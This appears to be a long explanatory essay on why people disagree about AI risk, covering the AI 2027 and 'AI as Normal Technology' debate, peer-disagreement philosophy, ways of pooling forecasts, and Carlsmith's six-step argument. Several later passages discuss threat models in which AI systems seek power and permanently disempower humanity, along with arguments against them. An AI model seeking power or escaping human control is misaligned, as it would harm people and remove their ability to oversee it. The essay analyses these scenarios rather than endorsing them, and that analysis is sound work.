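This pattern makes the dispute hard to settle with evidence. If both sides expect AI to pass nearly every benchmark by 2028, seeing this happen should not move either side towards the other. Separating the two views requires other evidence, and the statement describes joint work on measures that would show early which of the two futures was coming.

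The sides also agree less than their shared predictions suggest. Many of these predictions are only that something is possible, or that nobody would be very surprised by it, and two people can accept such a statement while one thinks the event 20% likely and the other 80%. The sides already disagree about what current benchmarks mean. *AI 2027* treats tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close AI is to automating that research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks in general measure real work poorly.

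The long-run dispute doesn't fit neatly into Cunningham's division between the AI and the economics. Both sides accept that AI might come to do much of AI research, but they disagree about what would happen next. *AI 2027* predicts rapid gains in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world experience to hold AI back. In their view, engineers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory and release it afterwards, because AI can become that capable only through use in the world. If they are right, slow adoption also slows capability gains, so a forecast of adoption is partly a forecast of capabilities.

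### Why it is hard to meet in the middle

Many people have tried to find a position between the two views, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider very difficult. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe each view as a complete picture of how technology affects society, with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of reading evidence. Mixing parts of each can therefore produce a position that contradicts itself. They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be altogether wrong than slightly wrong.

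The *AI 2027* team ask Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, and the two answer that it will look much like 2025. The team then ask about 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of a detailed answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such detailed scenarios make sense only if capabilities largely determine the future. They believe institutions and political choices will shape the outcome, so they see no point in describing it in detail beforehand.

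The two sides also disagree about how much depends on whether AI can improve itself. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, was surprised that the essay said so little about self-improvement, which matters a great deal to his view. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI and better technical design can't remove them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement, but the question is still much less central to their view than to Alexander's.

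A similar confusion arose over Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there is no reason evolution would have given humans the best possible forecasting ability. Both points are reasonable, but Alexander was comparing AI with unaided people, while Narayanan and Kapoor meant people using tools, including AI, whose abilities improve as the tools do.

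Narayanan and Kapoor think the two sides disagree even about the present, particularly about how fast people and firms are adopting AI. This is encouraging, because researchers can measure current adoption but not the world of 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor want to put more effort into such measurements, and they are developing tests to show when AI agents are capable enough to transform particular fields.

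Narayanan and Kapoor's case against a middle ground is weaker than they suggest, partly because, as they note, their economic and safety arguments overlap little. The economic argument is that adoption will be slow however good AI becomes, and the safety argument is that people can keep AI under control even without solving the alignment problem. They acknowledge that a person could consistently accept one and not the other. Someone who expects slow growth but fears losing control of AI therefore holds a coherent position between the two camps. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their own view may be the middle ground, since they compare AI to electricity and expect larger effects on jobs than many economists do.

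Their view gives people who follow AI news little reason to change their minds. They write that disappointment with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, should not have made anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone less so. This is because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance quickly.

### What people argue about in public

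In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of disagreement in everything guests said about the risks and effects of AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to break the arguments down into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them.

Each premise belonged to one of five types: current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition, or value judgement. The models also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but didn't state. They then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They counted a contradiction as a root if resolving it would also resolve others.

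The table shows how often each kind of premise was at the root of a disagreement and, in brackets, how common it was in the arguments overall. If the first figure is well above the second, people disagreed about that kind of claim unusually often. Definitions make up the remainder.

| Root of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
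| Forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Values | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

About two thirds of root disagreements on existential risk concerned forecasts or causes, and about a ninth concerned values. The disagreement between the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is typical. LeCun thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure, which depends on what AI would do.

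Arguments about AI companions were the exception, because values appeared in them more often than in the other two debates. However, the sample was small and the excess over the figure in brackets was not statistically significant. The podcast guests Eugenia Kuyda and Andrew Huberman, for example, both accept that chatbots can make people feel less lonely, but Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is worth as much as comfort from a person.

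The study covers one programme, whose guests mostly discuss science and technology, and this may have reduced the number of moral arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but identifying which premise is at the root of a disagreement is harder than extracting an argument. The analysis also covers only what people say, and the language models had to infer the 42.5% of value judgements that speakers left unstated.

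Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 adversarial collaboration as independent support for their finding that the dispute is not mainly moral. The project's results are compatible with that finding, although it wasn't designed to test whether the camps had different moral values. Some sceptics in the project accepted that even a small chance of extinction deserves serious precautions, which suggests that they too cared about the outcome but disagreed about how likely it was.

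Disputed forecasts often depend on whether history will repeat itself. In the debate about jobs, the most common optimistic argument was that automation has always moved people into higher-level work. Pessimists replied that this will not happen when machines can do the thinking as well. Both sides know this history but disagree about whether it applies to AI.

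## Whose judgement each side counts

Two people can compare their arguments about AI, find the premises on which they differ, and still fail to agree. Each has learned that a capable person looked at the same material and rejected their conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether that fact alone should change anyone's mind.

The debate is mostly about epistemic peers. You count someone as your peer on a question if, before thinking it through, you would expect each of you to be equally likely to be right if you disagreed. In this section, Alice is an AI researcher who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and Bob is a superforecaster who puts it at 0.12%. Their estimates are the final medians of the two camps of 2023.

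### The case for giving ground

The philosopher Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend watch a horse race, and you are confident that Horse A won while your friend is equally confident that Horse B did. If you could reasonably be 70% sure that you were right, you could be 70% sure each time you disagreed about a later race. After many such races, you could be almost certain that your friend had made most of the mistakes, without ever having seen an official result. Elga thinks this is absurd, and concludes that you should be only 50% sure that you were right.

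Nobody can yet check forecasts about 2100 against what happens. If Alice favours her own view each time she and Bob disagree, she will come to think he is a poor judge without having checked any of his answers.

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen calls the principle behind this kind of argument Independence. Under this principle, when you assess someone's opinion to decide whether to revise your own, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your own. Otherwise a layman could dismiss any number of experts by reasoning that his claim is true, so they must be wrong. In Christensen's main example, two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Even most philosophers who resist changing their opinions in other disagreements accept that neither friend should remain much more confident in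 their own figure than in the other's.

Independence bars Bob from concluding that Alice has poor judgement on the grounds that she believes in a disaster that isn't going to happen. It also bars Alice from concluding that Bob hasn't understood the alignment problem on the grounds that anyone who understood it would be worried. Either may point to things outside the argument, such as the other's past accuracy, time spent on the subject, or signs of bias.

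A peer's answer can also seem too absurd to deserve equal weight. If your share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and your friend says $280, you should trust your own answer. Elga explains that, before doing the sum, you would have expected an answer you found insane to be probably wrong. But if your friend finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been right in about half of such disputes, you should put the chance that you are right at 50%. Bob may find 20% preposterous and Alice may find 0.12% reckless, but neither reaction is strong evidence without a record of whose sense of absurdity is more reliable.

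### The case for standing firm

Kelly (2011) objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view neglects the evidence that two disagreeing peers started with. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in a claim. You read it correctly, but your peer misreads it and arrives at 0.8. The equal weight view sends you both to 0.5, so you must move as far as the person who made the mistake. If the evidence supports 0.3 and two people misread it, arriving at 0.7 and 0.9, the view lets them settle on 0.8 and consider themselves reasonable. Two researchers who are worried about AI could reinforce each other's misreading in this way, as could two sceptics.

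In earlier work, Kelly held that how far each person should move depends on whose opinion better reflected the evidence. In the later paper, he denies that the person who got it right can simply ignore a peer. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should lose some confidence if many colleagues independently call it unsound, because people who are right can't be certain that they are. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and what peers made of it.

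This standard is plausible, but it gives Alice and Bob little practical guidance. Under it, whichever of them read the evidence better should move less, and each thinks they were the one who did. Kelly accepts that bad reasoning can feel just like good reasoning to the person doing it.

Kelly's view doesn't justify much stubbornness in a large dispute either. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. So someone who regarded all the forecasters in the 2022 tournament as peers, and thought they had reached their views independently, would have strong reason to move towards the group. But the forecasters argued in teams, and many people on each side had probably learned the subject from the same sources.

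Christensen answers Kelly that conciliation only tells people how to respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's disagreement. Someone who misread the rest of the evidence can respond correctly to that piece and still hold an unreasonable belief. Christensen also argues that a peer's opinion is a check on your reasoning in a way that your own opinion can't be. If you work out that your share of a restaurant bill is $43, noticing that you got $43 should not make you more confident, but hearing that your friend also got $43 should.

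The right response therefore depends on who is responding. If a government adviser studies the evidence on AI and reaches Bob's figure, one informed person agrees with the adviser and one doesn't, so the adviser should end up closer to Bob than to Alice. Bob has only Alice to compare himself with, and she disagrees, so he should move further towards her than the adviser does, even though he and the adviser have read the same things.

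Kelly also doubts that a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. If I have a credence of 0.7 and you are slightly less confident, we may both be reasonable, and then it is unclear why either of us should change our credence. Different priors could put Alice and Bob in the same position. But the difference in Kelly's example is slight, while Alice's and Bob's odds differ by a factor of about 200.

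Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out a further difficulty with the equal weight view. Not everyone believes it, so it seems to require its own supporters to become less confident in it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues in the view's defence that if evidence of our own fallibility should affect our other beliefs at all, something like conciliation probably follows. Weatherson's objection is serious for a universal rule, but it gives Bob no reason to think he is a better judge than Alice.

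### Where the middle is

Suppose Alice and Bob do decide to meet in the middle. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. They could instead take the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of the product. Alice's odds are 0.25 and Bob's are about 0.0012, so the geometric mean is about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

Both results give the two opinions equal weight. With the ordinary average, each person's estimate moves about ten percentage points, halving Alice's and multiplying Bob's by 84. With the geometric mean, each person's odds change by a factor of about 14.

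Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that the right formula depends on how the two numbers came about. These are the results of applying their formulas to Alice and Bob:

| Method | Result | A situation in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 10.06% | One of two accounts of the situation applies, and each is equally likely to be the one |
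| Take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.70% | Both people started at 50% and have independent evidence, but both overstate its strength twofold on the log-odds scale |
| Multiply the odds, shared prior of 50% | 0.03% | Both people started at 50%, have independent evidence and weigh it correctly |
| Multiply the odds, shared prior of 1% | 2.9% | The same, but both started at 1% |
| Multiply the odds, shared prior of 0.01% | 75% | The same, but both started at 0.01% |

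The last three rows show that the correct combined probability can be higher or lower than both opinions. If both people started at 50%, both have found evidence against a catastrophe, and together they have more of it than either has alone, so the combined figure is lower than both opinions. If both started at 0.01%, both have found evidence for a catastrophe, so the combined figure is higher than Alice's. The rule doesn't suit the real camps, who had read much of the same material and probably didn't share a prior. But it shows how much information is missing from a p(doom) when nobody knows the prior behind it.

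*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains that the geometric mean gives much more weight to low probabilities than the ordinary average does. If Bob lowered his estimate to 0.0001%, the lowest final figure in the 2023 project, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. The lower figure makes sense if Bob knows something that justifies such confidence. But if one engineer says a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a trillion, the geometric mean is about one in a million, and it would still be foolish to cross, because the second engineer might be wrong.

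*Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the ordinary average to someone who has two experts' figures and no idea which expert to trust. An outsider who thinks that either Alice or Bob has basically the right picture of AI, but can't tell which, should therefore be near 10%. An outsider who thinks both estimates are distorted readings of broadly similar considerations has more reason to be near 1.7%. The outsider therefore needs a view about why Alice and Bob disagree before choosing how to combine their estimates.

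### Whether they are peers at all

Elga's argument applies only to people who count each other as peers, and Elga thinks this is rare in disputes about politics and morals. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and what role rights play in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about that too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to move toward Beth's opinion.

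Alice and Bob are in a similar position. They disagree about what benchmarks measure, how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and whether AI could improve itself without help from people. Alice may conclude from this that Bob is a poor judge of AI risk, and Bob may conclude the same about her. On Elga's account, if Alice thinks Bob has been wrong often enough about related questions, his disagreement should make her more confident. Each would then count mainly the judgement of people who already think as they do, and participants in the 2023 project seem to have treated changes of mind in the same way.

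This reasoning resembles the mistake in the horse race, because Alice hasn't seen the answers to the related questions either. If she once regarded Bob as her equal on those questions, she can't downgrade him merely by assuming that he was wrong wherever they disagreed. She needs evidence about his judgement that doesn't depend on her views about AI, and he needs the same kind of evidence about hers.

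Credentials don't help much in deciding whose judgement to trust. Karnofsky argues in *AI Timelines* that no field of experts studies when transformative AI will arrive. The question draws on machine learning, neuroscience, economics, history and the philosophy of probability, and no job or degree covers them all. Karnofsky compares relying only on AI researchers to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. These companies know part of the subject, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. Since Karnofsky wrote, the LEAP panel has begun regularly collecting forecasts from hundreds of specialists in several fields, but it doesn't show which of them to trust when they disagree.

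Bob's credential is his forecasting record, which shows that he is careful with probabilities and doesn't get carried away by the news. But he earned it on questions that resolved quickly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the questions that resolved by mid-2025, and their accuracy on those questions had no clear relation to how high they estimated the long-range risks to be.

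### Who joins each group

The views of a professional group are also hard to interpret if people join it because of those views. Suppose 1,000 able people hear the case for AI risk and it persuades 50 of them. Forty of those 50 go to work on AI safety, as do ten of the other 950, perhaps because they like the technical problems. Then 80% of AI safety researchers would find the case persuasive, although it persuaded only 5% of the people who heard it. An outsider who took the 80% as the verdict of experts would greatly overestimate how persuasive able people find the case.

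The 5% isn't a considered judgement either, since most of the 950 may have thought about the question for only an hour. The outsider would need to know how people's views changed after they joined, and what happened to those who left.

Selection affects superforecasters too. People earn the title by succeeding on short-range questions, where it is often a good bet that little will change. If Bob's habits suit those questions, other superforecasters will tend to share them. Thirty superforecasters who agree would then provide fewer than thirty independent checks on Alice's view, and the same applies to AI safety researchers who agree in rejecting Bob's.

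Many AI safety researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risk. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on surveys of the movement's members and on interviews, including 46 with people in effective altruism and neighbouring circles between 2016 and 2021. Most members are white men aged 25 to 34 who live in the United States or Britain and lean to the left. More than 90% have a higher-education degree, and 46% are vegan. One interviewee said that the main advocates for the movement's causes had no academic or professional background in them, and that "everybody is self-taught".

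These figures describe effective altruists in general, not AI safety researchers, many of whom have technical training and no connection to the movement. Still, they make it less likely that people in this circle reached their views independently. Karnofsky agrees that the discussion has been small, homogeneous and insular, but he rejects the conclusion that everyone should wait for a mature field, because anyone who always waits for one will never be among the first to notice a real danger. His argument is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't make agreement among the people who noticed it stronger evidence.

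### Whether the disagreement is too deep for argument

Perhaps Alice and Bob can't find a neutral test of judgement because no such test exists. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Fogelin claims that arguments work only against a background of shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. Two people who disagree about how many triples a baseball player hit last year can look it up, because both trust the record book. In a deep disagreement, the background principles themselves conflict. Both people may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and may accept all the same facts, as opponents in the abortion debate can agree about when a foetal heartbeat begins. Fogelin thinks that reasons can't settle such a dispute, which leaves only other kinds of persuasion.

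The Philosophers' Magazine's *Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement* suggests two signs of a deep disagreement: it spreads to many other questions, and it involves general principles about what to trust. In its example, a creationist and a scientist who disagree about the age of the Earth soon find they also disagree about human origins and carbon dating. The dispute about AI spreads in much the same way and is partly about what to trust, since Bob relies more on past frequencies and Alice more on reasoning about how AI systems would behave.

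*The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement* (Melchior, 2024) sets out the philosopher Michael Lynch's stricter conditions for deep disagreement. The two sides must share a goal, such as finding the truth. They must hold rival principles about which method is most reliable, and these principles must be able to lead to incompatible beliefs. There must be no further principle, accepted by both sides, that settles the matter, and each side must be able to defend its principle only by reasoning in a circle.

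Alice and Bob meet the conditions about goals and rival methods, at least roughly, but probably not the others. Both think a forecasting method should be judged by how its forecasts turn out, so they could in principle compare how past frequencies and theoretical reasoning have done on earlier questions about technology. Agreeing on which earlier questions are similar enough would be difficult, but evidence and argument can reduce that difficulty. Between 2025 and 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel also moved closer together on AI's likely impact, which is hard to explain if facts can't affect their disagreement. But that narrowing concerned impact, not extinction, and an answer about extinction may take so long to arrive that the dispute looks deep for practical purposes.

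Melchior would drop the term "deep disagreement", partly because writers use it both for disputes that are hard to resolve and for disputes about profound questions. This is good advice for debates about AI. Saying "we disagree about fundamentals" can end a conversation that would continue if people named the specific dispute, such as how well theoretical arguments have predicted new technologies.

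### Explanations by motive

People on each side often explain the other's views by motive. Sceptics may suspect that worried researchers enjoy how important a looming catastrophe makes their work. Karnofsky describes this suspicion as the thought that AI risk is a story smart people tell themselves about their place in history, and admits he has felt it himself. Worried researchers may suspect that sceptics don't want to believe something so unpleasant, or fear looking foolish.

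Money can influence opinions about AI in several directions. A company that sells AI gains if investors think its products will transform the economy, and loses if regulators think they will kill people, although talk of danger can also make a product sound powerful. Philanthropic funding can influence opinions too. *AI Timelines* discloses that many of the reports behind its estimates came from Open Philanthropy, of which Karnofsky was then co-chief executive. Open Philanthropy had outside specialists review most of those reports. A researcher whose salary depends on a funder's concern about AI risk has a reason to stay concerned, while an academic who has publicly called the concern hype has a reason to keep rejecting it.

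Party loyalty might also shape opinions about AI, but the evidence is limited. In the AP-NORC survey, Democrats were 22 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly, but majorities of both parties said so. The survey can't show whether party loyalty produced the gap or whether the parties attract people who already differ in, say, their trust in regulation. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same statement about AI and randomly attributing it to a Democrat or a Republican. We could infer little about Alice and Bob from even a large effect among the public, since people who have spent 80 hours on the arguments have much more than a party label to base their opinions on.

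The best evidence that temperament affects these opinions comes from the 2022 tournament, where people who gave high probabilities of disaster from AI tended to do the same for other causes. That pattern might reflect a gloomy disposition, or equally a considered belief that modern societies are fragile, which would be a reason to worry about all of these dangers.

Jern and colleagues showed that two sides can move apart on the same evidence through sound reasoning from different background beliefs. Psychologists have often taken such polarisation as a sign of motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants and finding the reasons afterwards. But some participants in the study's diagnosis task became more confident after seeing contradictory test results, although they had no obvious stake in which disease an imaginary patient had. So if Alice and Bob both become more confident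 in their opposing views after reading about the same AI incident, that is only weak evidence that either is fooling themselves.

Someone's motive for making a claim at most makes their statement weak evidence, and doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a chief executive would announce that AGI is close with 90% probability if it were close and with 80% probability if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so a listener who started at 20% should move to about 22%. People sometimes lower their estimate when they hear hype from a company they distrust, but the listener should do so only if the executive would be more likely to make the announcement if AGI weren't close. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic who would have called AI overhyped in any case.

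Unlike an announcement, an argument has steps that a listener can check, whatever the speaker's motives. Anyone can also accuse the other side of bias, and if Alice and Bob discount each other's views for bias by about the same amount, neither gains an advantage.

Under Independence, bias can still be a legitimate reason to discount someone, so long as the evidence for it isn't just that the person reached the wrong conclusion. Fogelin adds that charges of bias and pig-headedness both appeal to common ground. Biased people are accused of suppressing facts that count against their own side, and pig-headed people of clinging to a view despite reasons whose force they would recognise if they had less at stake. This suggests a test that each side could apply to itself. Alice could ask whether she would accept an equally long chain of theoretical steps if it led to the conclusion that AI is safe.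 Bob could ask whether he would find "this has never happened before" as reassuring if it were said about a danger he already took seriously.

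## The sense of what is reasonable

Suppose Bob picks up an essay arguing that AI systems will one day take control from humanity. By the second page he thinks it is silly. He hasn't found a mistake in the argument, and he may not have reached the argument yet, but he feels that things like that just don't happen. This is a reasonableness intuition, a quick sense that a scenario is or isn't the kind of thing that happens, formed before or apart from checking the argument for it. Alice may have one too, and find it plainly unreasonable to expect that people will build machines much cleverer than themselves and that life will carry on much as before.

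People also say "that's absurd" for reasons that have little to do with this feeling, and a reply that addresses one reason often doesn't address another. Bob may have a low base rate in mind. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. The listener doubts this because very few startups have become anything like Google, and the founder can dispute which companies should be counted.

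Or Bob may have found a flaw in the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the premise that AI systems with all sorts of goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He agrees that power is useful, but so is money, and he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A catastrophe requires AI systems that would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. He thinks none of the leading arguments establish that there will be any, which gives anyone who disagrees a specific premise to defend.

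A burden-of-proof rule applies to a whole class of claims. A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* describes machine learning researchers who doubt that abstract theory can support strong conclusions without directly relevant data. People who hold this rule should apply it to dull theoretical conclusions as well as alarming ones, and the right data would satisfy them. Bob may also be protecting his reputation. If he privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but calls the idea silly because his colleagues would laugh at him for taking it seriously, his remark is poor evidence of what he believes.

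### How people judge what is plausible

People often judge how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

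How easily people can imagine something also affects how likely they think it is. In an earlier experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants, including K, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Most of them (105) thought the first position was more common for a majority of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words that begin with K. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine having a made-up disease. Students who tried to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read the description. Failing to picture something can make it seem less likely, even though that failure doesn't show that it is unlikely.

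AI catastrophe is very hard to picture. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, recalls that when he first heard about it in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but at a gut level he still expected normality. When he asked a passer-by at the institute where he worked how an AI would kill everyone, the man suggested "whirling knives". Nuclear war made Carlsmith think of charred cities, and pandemics made him think of hazmat suits, but AI brought nothing to mind.

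Detailed scenarios can mislead in the opposite direction. Each extra event in a story about AI takeover makes the whole story less probable, but may make it more convincing, as adding the invasion of Poland did. So the same person might give too little credence to the general claim that people could lose control of AI and too much to one vivid account of how it happens.

Feelings about a conclusion also affect how people check the argument. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people whether conclusions followed logically from the premises they had read. These are the shares of arguments that people accepted:

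| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People rejected nearly half of the valid arguments whose conclusions they found unbelievable, and accepted most of the invalid ones whose conclusions they liked. Bob is therefore at some risk of seeing a flaw in a sound argument, and Alice, who finds the conclusion natural, is at risk of overlooking a real flaw.

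### Reasoning backwards from a bizarre conclusion

Still, rejecting an argument because of its conclusion can be good reasoning. Someone who reads a short algebraic proof that 1 equals 2 is right to be sure that it contains an error, even if they can't spot the hidden division by zero. Many people treat the case for AI catastrophe the same way. They find the conclusion bizarre and infer that at least one premise must be false.

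Anyone who reasons like this owes a change in their other credences. Suppose an argument has five premises that together entail its conclusion, and Bob gives each premise 90%. His doubts about the five add up to at most 50%, so he must think there is at least a 50% chance that all five are true, however they are related. The conclusion is true whenever all the premises are, so its probability can't be lower than that:

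P(conclusion) ≥ P(all five premises) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.50

If Bob still holds the conclusion at 1%, his credences are incoherent. To keep it at 1%, assuming the premises are independent, he has to lower each premise from 90% to about 40%, or keep four at 90% and lower the fifth to about 1.5%. The second option means treating a premise he had found very plausible as almost certainly false.

He could also raise the conclusion to 50%, or move both figures part of the way. Logic rules out his original combination, but how he should revise it depends on what supports each number. We know that 1 doesn't equal 2 with far more certainty than we know that any particular line of algebra is correct. Nobody knows with similar certainty that AI won't cause a catastrophe.

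A feeling of absurdity is evidence, and Bob can ask how strong it is. Suppose that, among claims of this general kind, he finds 90% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones absurd. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 3, which would move him from 50% to 25%. To get from 50% to 1% he needs a ratio of 1 to 99, so he would have to find false claims absurd 99 times as often as true ones. Few people have tested their sense of absurdity well enough to know whether it is that reliable.

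Thorstad's approach shows the advantage of stating the premise explicitly. He doubts that capable AI systems would misread their instructions badly enough to harm everyone. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

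Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had already given a reason to be cautious about such examples. If engineers program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it want to win, even once it knows what people mean by "good". One chat is better evidence that a system knows what people value than that it values the same things. That gives Thorstad and Carlsmith something specific to investigate, which they wouldn't have if one of them had only called the conclusion bizarre.

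### Clever arguments for false conclusions

Scott Alexander, who takes AI risk seriously, gives a strong defence of stubbornness in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, a writer who rearranged ancient history around cosmic disasters. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks, who were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

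If false arguments in some field sound just as convincing to you as true ones, then being convinced by an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your prior. Alexander thinks most people are in this position on most subjects, because a skilled salesman or politician could talk them into nearly anything. Refusing every belief that sounds weird is a crude defence, but it works. He suggests that doctors are sensible to ignore exciting new studies, because so many of them turn out to be wrong.

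Alexander admits that the habit has drawbacks. What sounds weird depends on where you grew up, and in some circles it is weird to believe that astrology doesn't work. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but they are also the only ones who can notice that something everybody takes for granted is false. Alexander applies the habit only to notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about.

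This policy is reasonable for someone who has spent an evening on AI risk and can't tell a good argument about machine learning from a bad one. It fits the 2023 sceptics less well, since they had spent 80 hours on the subject, although they distrust long theoretical arguments for similar reasons. The policy also assumes that there are professors to defer to, as there are in ancient history. Karnofsky argues that there are none in forecasting transformative AI.

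Long arguments deserve extra suspicion because small doubts compound, as they did in Teshi's calculation. Six independent steps that are each 80% likely have only about a 26% chance of all being true, so a reader who finds every step probable can end up accepting a conclusion that is probably false.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known long argument of this kind is Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so the probabilities can validly be multiplied.

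| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
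| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the estimate. Using low and high values for each premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

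Carlsmith's own argument also felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of the future of this type are generally wrong. But most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who worried about AI, which he thought would distort his judgement in ways that are hard to correct. He tried to allow for both doubts when he chose the probabilities. Their product therefore already includes some of his gut feeling, so Bob can't set it against his own as if it came from the argument alone.

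### When multiplying the steps misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such estimates the multiple-stage fallacy, and Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his explanation. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and put his chances at about 2%.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't imagine the earlier stages vividly enough. To judge a late stage of the race, Silver needed to ask what he would think of Trump after watching him win all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver instead pictured the weak candidate he had in mind in 2015.

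This mistake can be large. Suppose a candidate has a 75% chance of being stronger than he looks, in which case he clears each of six hurdles with 95% probability, and a 25% chance of being weak, in which case he clears each with 35% probability. His overall chance of clearing any one hurdle is 80%, and multiplying six of these gives the 26% above. But the hurdles are correlated, because the same hidden strength helps with all of them, so his true chance of clearing all six is 55%.

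Yudkowsky adds that people like middling probabilities. Someone who rarely goes above 80% for any single step can drive the probability of any claim towards zero by listing more steps, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to do so. Twenty steps at 80% each give a total probability of about 1%. The list may also leave out other routes to the same outcome.

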